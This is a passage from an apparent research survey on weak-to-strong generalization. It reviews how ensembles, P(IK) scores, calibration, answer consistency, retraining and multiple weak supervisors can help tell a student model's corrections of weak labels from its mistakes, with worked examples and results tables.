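| BEGIN | 55 | 34 | 62% |
| VitaminC | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| PAWS | 36 | 10 | 28% |
| All four | 182 | 84 | 46% |

When the ensemble disagreed with an original label, the original was therefore slightly more likely to be right than the ensemble. If all the labels that the ensemble agreed with were right, the original labels were about 87% accurate and the ensemble about 85%. Replacing every label the ensemble disagreed with would have made the data worse on three of the four datasets.

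The experts sided with the ensemble more often as its confidence rose. The researchers divided the disagreements into five bands of similar size, with boundaries at 65%, 80%, 95% and 99% confidence. Above 95%, more than two-thirds of the contested labels were wrong, and above 99% the ensemble's lead over the original labels was statistically significant.

The odds of a correction are 84 to 98 overall and at least 2 to 1 when confidence is above 95%. Passing that threshold therefore multiplies the odds by at least 2.3, which is a rough likelihood ratio. Confidence is a useful signal, but it was poorly calibrated on these cases if the true figure was close to two-thirds. The ensemble would then have been wrong nearly one time in three, when an ensemble that is at least 95% confident should be wrong at most one time in 20.

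Some of the rise may come from differences between the datasets, because the bands pool all four. If the ensemble was generally more confident on BEGIN, where 62% of disagreements were corrections, than on PAWS, where 28% were, confidence would appear to separate corrections from mistakes even if it did not within either dataset.

Nahum and colleagues found the same general trend for each of the four models, but it was clearer for Llama 3 and flatter for Mistral. Adding more model and prompt combinations to the ensemble improved both its accuracy and its detection of label errors.

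They repeated the analysis on SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries that crowd workers and experts had each rated from 1 to 5. They treated the crowd's ratings as the original labels and the experts' ratings as the truth, and counted a disagreement only if the ratings differed by more than one point. The ensemble, this time GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, was closer to the experts than the crowd was in every confidence band, even the lowest, and its lead again grew with confidence. When the labels are weaker, a model needs less confidence for its contradictions to be more likely right than wrong.

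#### How far the result carries over to a trained student

None of these language models had trained on the labels they contradicted, but a weak-to-strong student has, and the same paper suggests that this matters. The researchers also tested DeBERTa, a smaller model, after fine-tuning it on the original labels of other examples. Where the original and corrected labels agreed, 36% of examples were "consistent" and DeBERTa gave that answer 35% of the time. Where they differed, 58% were "consistent" according to the corrected labels, but DeBERTa gave that answer only 36% of the time. It had apparently learned from the flawed labels that "consistent" was rarer than it was. When the researchers scored the models against the corrected labels instead of the originals, GPT-4's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, while DeBERTa's fell from 0.84 to 0.80.

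The results also call for caution because the experts were two of the paper's authors. They could not see which answer came from the models, but they knew that every example they judged was disputed. The researchers also assumed that a label was right whenever the ensemble agreed with it. This doesn't affect the share of corrections, which depends only on disagreements, but it counts shared errors as correct answers and so overstates the accuracy of both the labels and the ensemble.

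In the training data, where they had no expert judgements, the researchers flipped labels that the ensemble confidently contradicted. At high confidence thresholds, models fine-tuned on the flipped labels did better than models fine-tuned on the originals, and flipping worked better than discarding the examples. Flipping the same number of labels at random did not help. This is indirect evidence that confident contradictions include many corrections, although the improvement does not show which contradictions are corrections.

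### Estimating whether the student can answer

Answer probabilities reflect how strongly the student prefers one answer, whereas P(IK) estimates whether that answer will be right. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) uses P(IK) to decide whether to train on the weak label or the student's own answer.

The training starts with a dataset that has true labels, usually the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a collection of science questions. The student, a 14-billion-parameter model called Qwen-14B, answers each question. Questions it answers correctly are labeled "I know", and the rest "I don't know". A small classifier is then added to the student, and the whole model is fine-tuned to predict these labels from the questions.

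On a new task without true labels, the student keeps its own answer if P(IK) is above 0.8. Otherwise, it trains on a mix of 90% the original weak label and 10% a weighted average of the labels for the other questions in the batch, with more weight on questions whose internal representations are more similar.

Lang, Huang and Li tested the method on three benchmarks: science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense reading comprehension (CosmosQA). They converted all three to two-answer tasks. The table shows accuracy with Qwen-1.8B as the weak supervisor.

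| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 83.8% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| Student, ordinary fine-tuning | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Student, P(IK) training but no selection | 90.0% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Student, full method | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Student trained on true labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

With the much weaker GPT-2 as supervisor, the full method recovered 65% of the performance gap on SciQ, 15% on BoolQ and 35% on CosmosQA, compared with 46%, 4% and 21% for ordinary fine-tuning. With either supervisor, it had the highest accuracy on every benchmark, but its lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.06 to 2.35 percentage points.

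In the version shown in the table's third row, the student learned to predict P(IK) from true labels on the science questions but still trained on every weak label, so P(IK) was not used to choose labels. This version produced about three-quarters of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning on SciQ, two-thirds on BoolQ and just over a third on CosmosQA. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on some true labels rather than from separating corrections from mistakes.

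Other variants suggest that the selection step helps too. Removing P(IK) lowered accuracy by between 0.7 and 2.5 percentage points, while removing the adjustment towards similar questions lowered it by between 0.3 and 0.7. The choice of training data for P(IK) mattered less. Accuracy on SciQ and BoolQ varied by less than one point whether P(IK) was trained on science questions, CosmosQA or Winogrande (a test of commonsense reasoning).

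The method assumes that P(IK) still works on a task for which it had no true labels. Lang, Huang and Li tested this by comparing a classifier trained on each task with one trained only on the science questions. The figures are AUROCs for predicting whether the student's answer is right.

| Test task | Trained on the same task | Trained on science questions |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| BoolQ | 0.85 | 0.79 |
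| CosmosQA | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Winogrande | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 0.69 | 0.48 |

P(IK) transferred well to similar tasks but poorly to harder ones, and on the mathematics problems it did slightly worse than chance. This is a serious limitation for weak-to-strong training, where true labels are most likely to be available on easy tasks but the score is most needed on hard ones. The AUROCs also cover all questions, so they do not measure how well P(IK) separates corrections from mistakes.

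In each of the paper's six examples of P(IK) scores, the question is whether a proposed answer is correct. In the three with scores of 99.6%, the proposed answer is right, such as "cancer" for the disease that results when the cell cycle is no longer regulated. In the three with scores of about 13%, it is a near miss, such as "acid snow" for what forms when nitrogen and sulphur oxides dissolve in rain. Six examples are too few to establish a pattern, but if P(IK) is generally high for true statements and low for near misses, filtering by P(IK) would tend to reject the student's answer when the student correctly spots a subtle error that the supervisor missed.

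### Calibration after training on weak labels

Training on weak labels changes the student's confidence along with its answers. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a limit on how far the student's calibration can move from the supervisor's. For a two-answer task, it amounts to

|student's ECE − supervisor's ECE| ≤ √(1 − e^(−D))

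where D is the average KL divergence between the supervisor's probabilities and the student's, which measures how much they differ. If D is 0, the student has copied the supervisor's probabilities and inherits its calibration error exactly. The limit soon becomes loose. A D of 0.01 is roughly the divergence between a 70% and a 76% probability, and it already allows the two calibration errors to differ by 10 percentage points.

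The researchers then trained small language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families to predict which of two replies people judge less harmful. Larger students tended to have higher calibration errors. As the supervisor got larger, the student's error first fell and then rose, which the researchers attribute to a trade-off between the supervisor's calibration and the student's divergence from it.

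Longer training made the students imitate their supervisors more closely. Their calibration error (ECE) fell, but so did their accuracy, and the largest GPT-2 student eventually did worse than its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2 model. The better calibration was a side effect of imitation. A perfect copy of a well-calibrated supervisor would also be well calibrated, but it would leave no disagreements to sort into corrections and mistakes. Choosing the version of a student with the lowest ECE could therefore mean choosing the one that has copied the most errors.

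### Overconfidence after post-training

Many students will have gone through post-training, which trains a pretrained model to follow instructions and produce replies that people prefer, making it an assistant. Post-training often makes a model more accurate but overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites one explanation, that optimising for human preferences concentrates probability on a few answers and neglects others that may be correct.

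In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 12 post-trained models on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions. For eight of them, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, the ECE of the answer probabilities ranged from 21 to 50 percentage points. The error was higher for seven of the eight when they were asked to state their confidence instead. For Llama-3-8B, for example, it rose from 23 points to 28, though averaging five stated values reduced it to 20.

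Larger models can have the same problem. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an ECE of 21 points for GPT-4o on MedMCQA. Stronger models released since then may be calibrated differently.

To reduce overconfidence without true labels, both papers use the model's pretrained version as a reference, since it is usually better calibrated. The obvious method is to choose the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the reference's. This works poorly when the two versions disagree, because the reference's confidence is then in its own answer, not the post-trained model's. Luo, Wang and colleagues prove that if there are k possible answers and the reference gives the post-trained model's answer a probability below 1/k, the best temperature for that case is infinite, which makes all answers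 equally likely.

In a two-answer task, every disagreement meets this condition. If an investigator treated a weak supervisor's answers as correct and fitted the temperature only to disagreements, the student's confidence would drop to 50% on both corrections and mistakes.

Luo, Wang and colleagues avoid this by fitting the temperature only where the two versions agree. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, this reduced the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7 to 8.6 points, slightly better than a temperature fitted with true labels (9.8 points). On MedMCQA, with pretrained Gemma-3-12B as the reference, it reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21 to 7 points. The method assumes that a temperature learned from agreements also suits disagreements, which are probably harder on average.

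Disagreements between the two versions are too common to ignore. In the models Luo, Lin and colleagues examined, the median disagreement rate was 29% on MedMCQA and 47% on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. They found that including about half of these cases gave better calibration than including none or all. Their method weights each disagreement using its relative support, which is the probability the reference gives the post-trained model's answer divided by the probability it gives its own answer. If the reference gives its own answer 50% and the post-trained model's answer 45%, relative support is 0.9. If it gives them 90% and 5%, relative support is about 0.06. The method then multiplies relative support by the average relative support from a few other pretrained models, which can lower the weight but never raise it.

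This reduced the average ECE from 6.7 to 5.1 points on MedMCQA and from 7.8 to 5.7 on MathQA, compared with fitting to agreements alone. These errors again cover all questions, so they don't measure calibration specifically where the models contradicted their references.

### The supervisor's own confidence

Relative support reflects the supervisor's confidence, which is a second source of evidence about a disagreement. In a two-answer task, if the supervisor gives its label probability r, its relative support for the student's answer is (1 − r)/r. If the supervisor is calibrated, this ratio is also the odds that its label is wrong.

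Suppose that student and supervisor are both calibrated, that both answers were equally likely beforehand, and that the two draw on independent evidence. If the student gives its answer a probability of p, then

odds of a correction = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r

A student with 90% confidence contributes odds of 9 to 1. Against a supervisor with 60% confidence, the odds of a correction are 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. Against a supervisor with 95% confidence, the odds are 9 to 19, or about 32%. So when the student is 90% confident, whether the disagreement is probably a correction or probably a mistake depends on the supervisor's confidence.

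Independence is doubtful for a student that learned from this supervisor. If the student's 90% confidence already reflects the supervisor's evidence, the formula counts that evidence twice and underestimates the probability of a correction.

A weaker conclusion requires only that the supervisor is calibrated. Among labels to which the supervisor gives a probability of r, a fraction 1 − r are wrong, and the student cannot correct more labels than are wrong. If it contradicts a fraction d of these labels, then

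share of corrections among them ≤ (1 − r)/d

For example, among 1,000 labels that the supervisor gives with 95% confidence, about 50 are wrong. If the student contradicts 200 of the 1,000, at most 50 of those disagreements, or 25%, are corrections, however confident the student is. If the student's average confidence on the 200 is 90%, it is overconfident by at least 65 points, and an investigator can discover this without any true labels.

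The limit is informative only where the supervisor is confident and the student often disagrees with it. Of 1,000 labels given with 60% confidence, about 400 are wrong, so all 200 disagreements could be corrections. The limit also fails if the supervisor is overconfident. If only 80% of labels given with 95% confidence are right, 200 of the 1,000 are wrong, and again every disagreement could be a correction.

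In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) develop a more general way to use a weaker but calibrated model to find a stronger one's errors. Two models are mutually calibrated if some set of true outcomes would make both calibrated. If no such set exists and the weaker model is calibrated, the stronger one cannot be. The researchers prove that one can adjust the stronger model's probabilities and be sure of improving them, without knowing the outcomes, exactly when the two models are not mutually calibrated and the weaker one is calibrated.

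In their example, two models predict whether an investment will double in value. The stronger model gives half the investments a 10% probability and the other half 70%, an average of 40%. The weaker model always gives 50% and is calibrated, so half the investments must double. The stronger model's average is therefore 10 points too low. The smallest adjustment that fixes this, measured by squared error, raises its probabilities to 20% and 80%. This reduces its mean squared error by 0.01, whichever half of the investments doubles.

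This adjustment can change how an investigator ranks the stronger model's answers. Before the adjustment, the model was 90% confident in its "no" answers and 70% confident in its "yes" answers. Afterwards it is 80% confident in both, so its "no" answers stop looking more reliable. A single temperature could not do this, because it raises or lowers confidence in both answers together.

Kong and colleagues used pretrained models to recalibrate their post-trained versions. In tests on three families of models with 8 billion parameters and three multiple-choice benchmarks, they report that this reduced ECE by over 40% with little change in accuracy. A weak supervisor could play the same role if it were well calibrated, as some small models are. The smallest Pythia supervisor that Yao and colleagues used had an ECE of only about 5 points, but they measured this on a task with true labels. On a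 task too hard for anyone to check, we would have to assume that the supervisor was well calibrated.

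## Consistency across samples, paraphrases and training seeds

Consistency is the degree to which a student's answer stays the same when an investigator asks the question again, rewords it or retrains the student with a different seed. A correction based on solid knowledge should persist through these changes, while a slip may not. But an error also persists if the repetition leaves its cause in place, so each kind of repetition tests for different errors.

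| What changes | What an unstable answer depends on | What can keep an error stable |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Decoding noise | Anything in the question or the student's training |
| Wording or order of options | Phrasing or position | A misconception, or a feature that rewording preserves |
| The question, to a logically linked one | How the student handles each question separately | A misconception that is coherent |
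| Training seed | Training noise | The weak labels and the pretrained model |
| Half of the weak labels | Particular labels | An error pattern that runs through both halves |
| Pretrained model | The student's own bias | Errors in the weak labels, or errors common to both pretrained models |

### Vote share and semantic entropy

The simplest measure is the vote share. The investigator samples many answers to the same question and computes

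vote share = samples giving the most common answer / all samples

Repeated sampling adds nothing to the confidence score if the student answers with a single token. At a temperature of 1, the vote share only estimates the token's probability, and with 21 samples the estimate is typically off by about 10 percentage points. Sampling helps when the student reasons before it answers, because each sample can then follow a different line of reasoning.

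Vote share also depends on the sampling settings. For a single-token choice between two answers, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds, so a 60% preference produces a vote share of about 69% and a 90% preference about 99%. At a temperature of 0, the student always gives the same answer. The higher vote share doesn't make the answer more likely to be right, so investigators should compare vote shares only at the same settings.

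Free-text answers need an extra step, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and group them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question, which a language model judges. The algorithm compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none matches. A cluster's probability P(c) is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, rescaled so that all the clusters add up to 1. Then

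semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

An entropy of 0 means that every sample had the same meaning. Without access to token probabilities, an investigator can use each cluster's share of the samples as P(c), which worked about as well. For example, if ten answers about what a function returns fall into clusters of six, three and one, the semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten were worded differently, skipping the clustering would give an entropy of 2.30 and make the student seem far less certain than it is.

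The clustering can go wrong when answers differ in detail. In one of the paper's examples, some answers gave a launch date of 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the algorithm put them in separate clusters and treated the model as uncertain. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that two versions of entailment clustering each agreed with a human rater's groupings on roughly 80–90% of pairs of answers.

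### An example with 21 samples

Suppose a weak supervisor labels two programs "safe", but one is dangerous and the other is harmless. The student reasons about each program 21 times, in independent samples. In each sample, the student has a 60% chance of calling the dangerous program unsafe and a 90% chance of calling the harmless one unsafe.

| | Dangerous program | Harmless program |
|---|---|---|
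| Chance that one sample is right | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that the majority is right | 83% | About 1 in 740,000 |
| Typical split, unsafe to safe | 13 to 8 | 19 to 2 |
| Vote share | 62% | 90% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Student's majority answer | Correction | Mistake |

Voting usually rescues the student on the dangerous program and almost always confirms its error on the harmless one. Both measures also rank the two disagreements the wrong way round. With 101 samples, the majority would be right about the dangerous program 98% of the time, but its error on the harmless program would be even more certain. Extra samples only measure more precisely which answer the student prefers. (For the same reason, training a student to agree with its own majority would reinforce both answers.)

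Inconsistent answers are stronger evidence than consistent ones. A program cannot be both safe and unsafe, so if 21 samples split 13–8, at least eight are wrong. If they split 21–0, either none or all of them are wrong. An investigator can therefore get a lower limit on the student's error rate without true labels, but not an upper limit. The lower limit doesn't show which side of the split contains the errors, and it applies only if the student was asked the same question every time.

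### Rewording the question

Paraphrasing a question can easily change its meaning. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write several paraphrases of each question and discarded those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. To filter out changes in meaning, they had GPT-4.1-mini check each paraphrase and a smaller model test whether it and the original entailed each other, and kept only those that passed both checks. Human annotators judged about 1,250 of the surviving pairs and found that 92–98% asked exactly the same thing, depending on the dataset.

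The researchers then tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. They turned off random sampling, so only the wording could change a model's answer. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1. An outcome is mixed if, for example, the model answered some versions of a question correctly and others incorrectly.

| | SimpleQA (facts) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 (harder maths) |
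|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original wording | 38.3% | 76.3% | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy, majority over all versions | 38.4% | 75.1% | 93.6% | 90.9% |
| Questions with mixed outcomes | 30% | 21% | 15% | 8% |

The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had mixed outcomes on 48% of the GSM8K problems. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were generally more consistent, but neither scale nor reasoning eliminated the inconsistency.

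Taking the majority over paraphrases changed many individual outcomes but hardly changed accuracy. On SimpleQA, it changed GPT-4.1's outcome on 14% of questions, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out. A student that answered by majority over paraphrases might therefore disagree with its supervisor on different cases without being right more often. Answers that vary across paraphrases are probably more useful as a warning about a particular disagreement than as votes to settle it.

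Faghih and colleagues interpret a right answer to at least one version of a question as a sign of latent knowledge. This is risky in a two-answer task, where a student guessing at random on six versions would be right at least once 98% of the time.

Paraphrase tests also check an assumption of Lang and colleagues' expansion argument, that the student treats neighbouring cases alike. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) builds on the same theory, which also covers cases that the supervisor leaves unlabelled. The theory bounds the student's error on those cases if the rate at which the student contradicts the weak labels, plus the rate at which it treats neighbours differently, is small enough.

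### Swapping the options and asking linked questions

When a student has to choose the better of two replies, A and B, the investigator can present them in both orders. Let p(A over B) be the probability that the student prefers A when A comes first, and p(B over A) the probability that it prefers B when B comes first. Then

swap consistency = 1 − |p(A over B) − (1 − p(B over A))|

A student that prefers A with 80% probability in both orders scores 1. A student that prefers whichever reply comes first with 80% probability scores 1 − |0.8 − 0.2| = 0.4. Resampling in only one order would not reveal this bias, because the same reply would always come first. Averaging the student's probabilities for A across the two orders gives (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5, so the position bias cancels out and leaves no preference.

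A student that gives 50% in both orders also scores 1 on swap consistency, although it favors neither option. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes a method that avoids rewarding this indifference by multiplying swap consistency by |2p − 1|, the margin between the two options, which is 0 when p = 0.5.

Logically linked questions test whether a student's answers are coherent. A claim and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1, so

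incoherence = |p(claim) + p(negation) − 1|

If a student gives 80% to "this program is safe" and 50% to "this program is not safe", its incoherence is 0.3. Suppose that it answers yes to both, or no to both, for 12% of programs. One answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 6% of all its answers are wrong. (One method for training probes applies the same constraint to a model's activations.)

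An investigator can also compare a student's answer with its answers to related questions. If the student calls a program safe, the investigator can ask whether the program sends data to an outside server, and whether it should. These questions may expose an error that every paraphrase of "is this program safe?" would miss. However, a student with a misconception can also answer related questions consistently. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures how consistently models apply the same concept across related prompts, including when they generate answers and when they evaluate them. In its medical case study, higher consistency was associated with greater vulnerability to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark performance.

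### How well consistency predicts correctness

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and word problems. It predicted whether an answer was right with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without clustering and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. They designed the method for arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample, and state that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

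Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared several kinds of repetition on 16 models. Besides resampling and paraphrasing, they tried adding a sentence that is on topic but irrelevant to the answer, such as "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before a word problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They took 30 samples with the original prompt and 30 with added sentences, and measured how far the distribution of answers shifted. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the models.

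| | Resampling | Paraphrasing | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| School statistics | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Results varied more between tasks than between methods. All three methods did well on word problems but only slightly better than chance on statistics. Paraphrasing was worse than plain resampling on every task, possibly because some paraphrases changed the meaning. Adding a sentence worked best on every task, but it shares a weakness with swap consistency. A student that guesses at random with and without the sentence shows no shift, so it appears perfectly consistent.

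These figures come from general benchmarks and are computed over all questions. None of the experiments had a weak supervisor, so none measured how well consistency separates a student's corrections from its mistakes. The AUROCs may be lower on only the questions where the student and supervisor disagree.

Wen and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion, mainly on the task of predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. They tuned earlier methods by hand and reached a PGR of at most 0.23, then had nine AI agents search for better methods. One method used swap consistency to adjust the student, then averaged the student's predictions over both orders of the replies and 16 training seeds. It reached a PGR of 0.93. Another method gave the untrained student each pair of replies in several prompt templates and both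 orders, and used the spread of the resulting margins to help estimate when the weak label was wrong. It reached 0.78.

These results suggest that consistency can help a student improve on its supervisor, but they do not show how much it helps. Both methods combine consistency with other signals, and Wen and colleagues report PGR, not how well any signal separates the student's corrections from its mistakes. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the PGRs partly reflect selection on the test data. When the researchers tried the margin-based method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, performance improved by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

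### Consistently wrong answers

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 random samples all match it in meaning. This definition is strict, because even the student that was wrong about the harmless program 90% of the time would give 15 wrong answers in a row only about 21% of the time. Their experiments used a lower temperature (0.5), which makes such runs more likely.

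They counted these errors on trivia and science questions in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors were much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. They then used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to measure how well different signals distinguish each kind of error from right answers. The ranges below are AUROCs across these four models and both sets of questions.

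| | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Answer probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy failed on these errors largely because of how they are defined, since errors that never vary have almost no entropy. But confidence also did much worse on them, so an investigator cannot rely on it to catch the errors that consistency checks miss.

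The effect of scale matters for weak-to-strong training because the student is the larger model. Suppose that a student's disagreements consist of 60 corrections, 25 mistakes from noise and 15 from a fixed bias. A test for stable answers passes 80% of the corrections, 20% of the noisy mistakes and all the biased ones. That leaves 48 corrections and 20 mistakes, so the test has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 and raises the share of corrections from 60% to 71%. Now suppose that a larger student makes the same corrections and biased mistakes but only 10 noisy mistakes. Its share of corrections is already 71% before the test. The test raises that only to 74%, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so consistency separates the larger student's corrections from its mistakes less well.

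Wu and colleagues found questions that models tend to get wrong consistently, especially in school statistics. They averaged accuracy and consistency over the 16 models and classed a question as "biased" if it had below-median accuracy and above-median consistency. Because the cutoffs are medians, the size of this group doesn't estimate how often models are consistently wrong. But its existence suggests that different models share some misconceptions.

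Comparing whole models by consistency can also mislead. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), smaller models that were more consistent across paraphrases tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), while more advanced models showed the opposite trend. A developer who chose the most consistent of several small students could therefore pick one of the least accurate.

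### Retraining the student

Changing the training seed changes the order of the examples and any random starting values. If a disagreement with the supervisor disappears under a new seed, it probably came from randomness in training. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that, on average, the rate at which two networks trained with different seeds disagree equals their error rate, provided that the ensemble of all possible seeds is well calibrated.

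This does not mean that the disagreements contain all the errors. Suppose two versions of a student both have error rate e on a two-answer task and disagree on a fraction δ of cases. Each is the only one wrong on δ/2 of the cases, so

both wrong = e − δ/2

If δ equals e, as the theorem predicts, the two versions share half their errors. With a 20% error rate, they would agree on a wrong answer in 10% of cases. The retrained image networks in Yan and colleagues' experiment shared more. Their figures imply that one network misclassified about three-quarters of the images that the other did. Those networks were trained from scratch. Students fine-tuned with different seeds usually start from the same pretrained weights, so they may share even more errors.

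Weak labels create a further problem because training on them probably calibrates the ensemble, if at all, to those labels rather than the true ones. The theorem would then imply only that two seeds disagree with each other about as often as each contradicts the supervisor, which an investigator can already check by counting.

*Effective Proxy for Human Labeling* (2023) trains models with different seeds to extract key phrases from text, uses a labelled test set to learn how their agreement relates to accuracy, and then estimates accuracy on unlabelled text. The estimate is an average for the model and does not show which answers are wrong. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) instead tries to find individual errors by making an ensemble disagree with the model more often where the model is wrong. When too few members agree with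 the model on a case, the method assigns that case a different label, retrains the ensemble with these labels included, and repeats. It counts the cases where agreement is still below the threshold at the end as errors. However, if the original training labels came from a weak supervisor, the ensemble could learn to contradict the student wherever the supervisor would.

#### Other halves of the labels and other pretrained models

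Training two students on different halves of the weakly labeled examples tests whether a student's disagreement with a weak label depends on particular training labels. As in Confident Learning, each student predicts labels only for the half it did not train on. Ten random splits give ten held-out predictions for each example. If nine of them contradict the weak label, the disagreement does not depend on a few influential examples.

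The test works best against scattered errors. If the supervisor makes a systematic error, both students can learn it, apply it to a case the supervisor happened to label correctly, and so make the same mistake in all ten splits. One method in Wen and colleagues' study trains on two halves in this way to produce cleaner labels. It reached a PGR of 0.62, though again in combination with other steps.

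Reseeding or splitting cannot remove a bias from the student's pretraining, but fine-tuning a different pretrained model on the same weak labels can expose it. Tan and colleagues found that on the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but Llama is larger and probably makes fewer errors in general. The models also had not been trained on the same weak labels, and such training could give them shared errors.

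### Shortcuts that survive repetition

A stable error often comes from a shortcut, a feature that usually goes with the right answer but does not determine it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created such shortcuts on purpose in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as birth city and employer, and trained small language models on descriptions of some of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise the attribute was random. They then tested whether signals such as answer probabilities and probes could detect false answers. Some worked well when ρ was 0, but most failed when it was 0.9.

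They also analyse a simplified setting where a shortcut predicts the label 99% of the time in one region of the inputs. They prove that, under some technical conditions, a class of regression models that fits its training data perfectly and still generalises becomes confident throughout that region, even on unseen cases. Changing the seed or resampling the training data would not help, because the shortcut would still be in the data.

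Wang and colleagues tested existing models on SimpleQA and measured how often the people, places and things in a question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. The stronger this association, the higher the vote share over ten samples. Some of the increase could come from correct answers, since strong associations are often true. But in the group with the strongest associations, most error-detection methods did barely better than chance on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. These methods relied on token probabilities, attention and probes, and none of them used vote share.

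Paraphrasing does not remove such a shortcut, because "Where was she born?" and "What is her place of birth?" both leave her surname in place. Code can contain a similar shortcut. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the AI agents discovered that they could group solutions by the model that wrote them, and that some groups contained more correct solutions than others. A student that learned to recognise the writing model's style would give stable answers however an investigator worded the question.

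An investigator can test for a shortcut by varying the feature it depends on. For programs, the investigator can have one model rewrite them all in a uniform style, rename their functions and remove their comments, then check that each program still behaves the same way. In a question about a real person, the investigator can replace the name with a description such as "the person who wrote this book", since a different surname would change the question. If the student's answer changes, it probably depended on the shortcut.

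The investigator should also run the reverse test, changing the correct answer while keeping the suspected shortcut. For example, they could insert a known vulnerability into a harmless program without changing its style or function names. The student's answer should then change from "safe" to "unsafe". Without this test, a student that calls every program unsafe would look perfectly consistent.

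## Agreement among several weak supervisors

Retraining a student on the same weak labels cannot expose a systematic error in them, but another supervisor may not make that error. When the student contradicts a weak label, an investigator can have other weak supervisors label the same case. If some of them agree with the student, it is more plausible that the student corrected an error. If they all agree with the original label, either the student is mistaken or all the supervisors get this type of case wrong.

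Suppose three supervisors, each right 70% of the time, judge a program that carries the weak label "safe". The student, which is right 85% of the time, calls it "unsafe". Assume both answers were equally likely beforehand and all four err independently. Each supervisor's vote multiplies the odds of its answer by 7/3, and the student's vote multiplies the odds of its answer by 85/15, or about 5.7. If all three supervisors vote "safe", their combined factor is 12.7, so the odds favor "safe" by about 2.2 to 1.

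Suppose the supervisors are all correct or all wrong together in 65% of cases, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook, and judge independently in the rest. Each is still correct 70% of the time. The table gives the probability that the student has made a correction.

| Supervisors who side with the student | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 31% | 67% |
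| One | 71% | 71% |
| Two | 93% | 93% |

When the supervisors share errors, a unanimous vote against the student is barely stronger evidence that the student is wrong than a two-to-one vote. A two-to-one vote is as strong as it would be without shared errors, because in this example the supervisors can split only when they judge independently.

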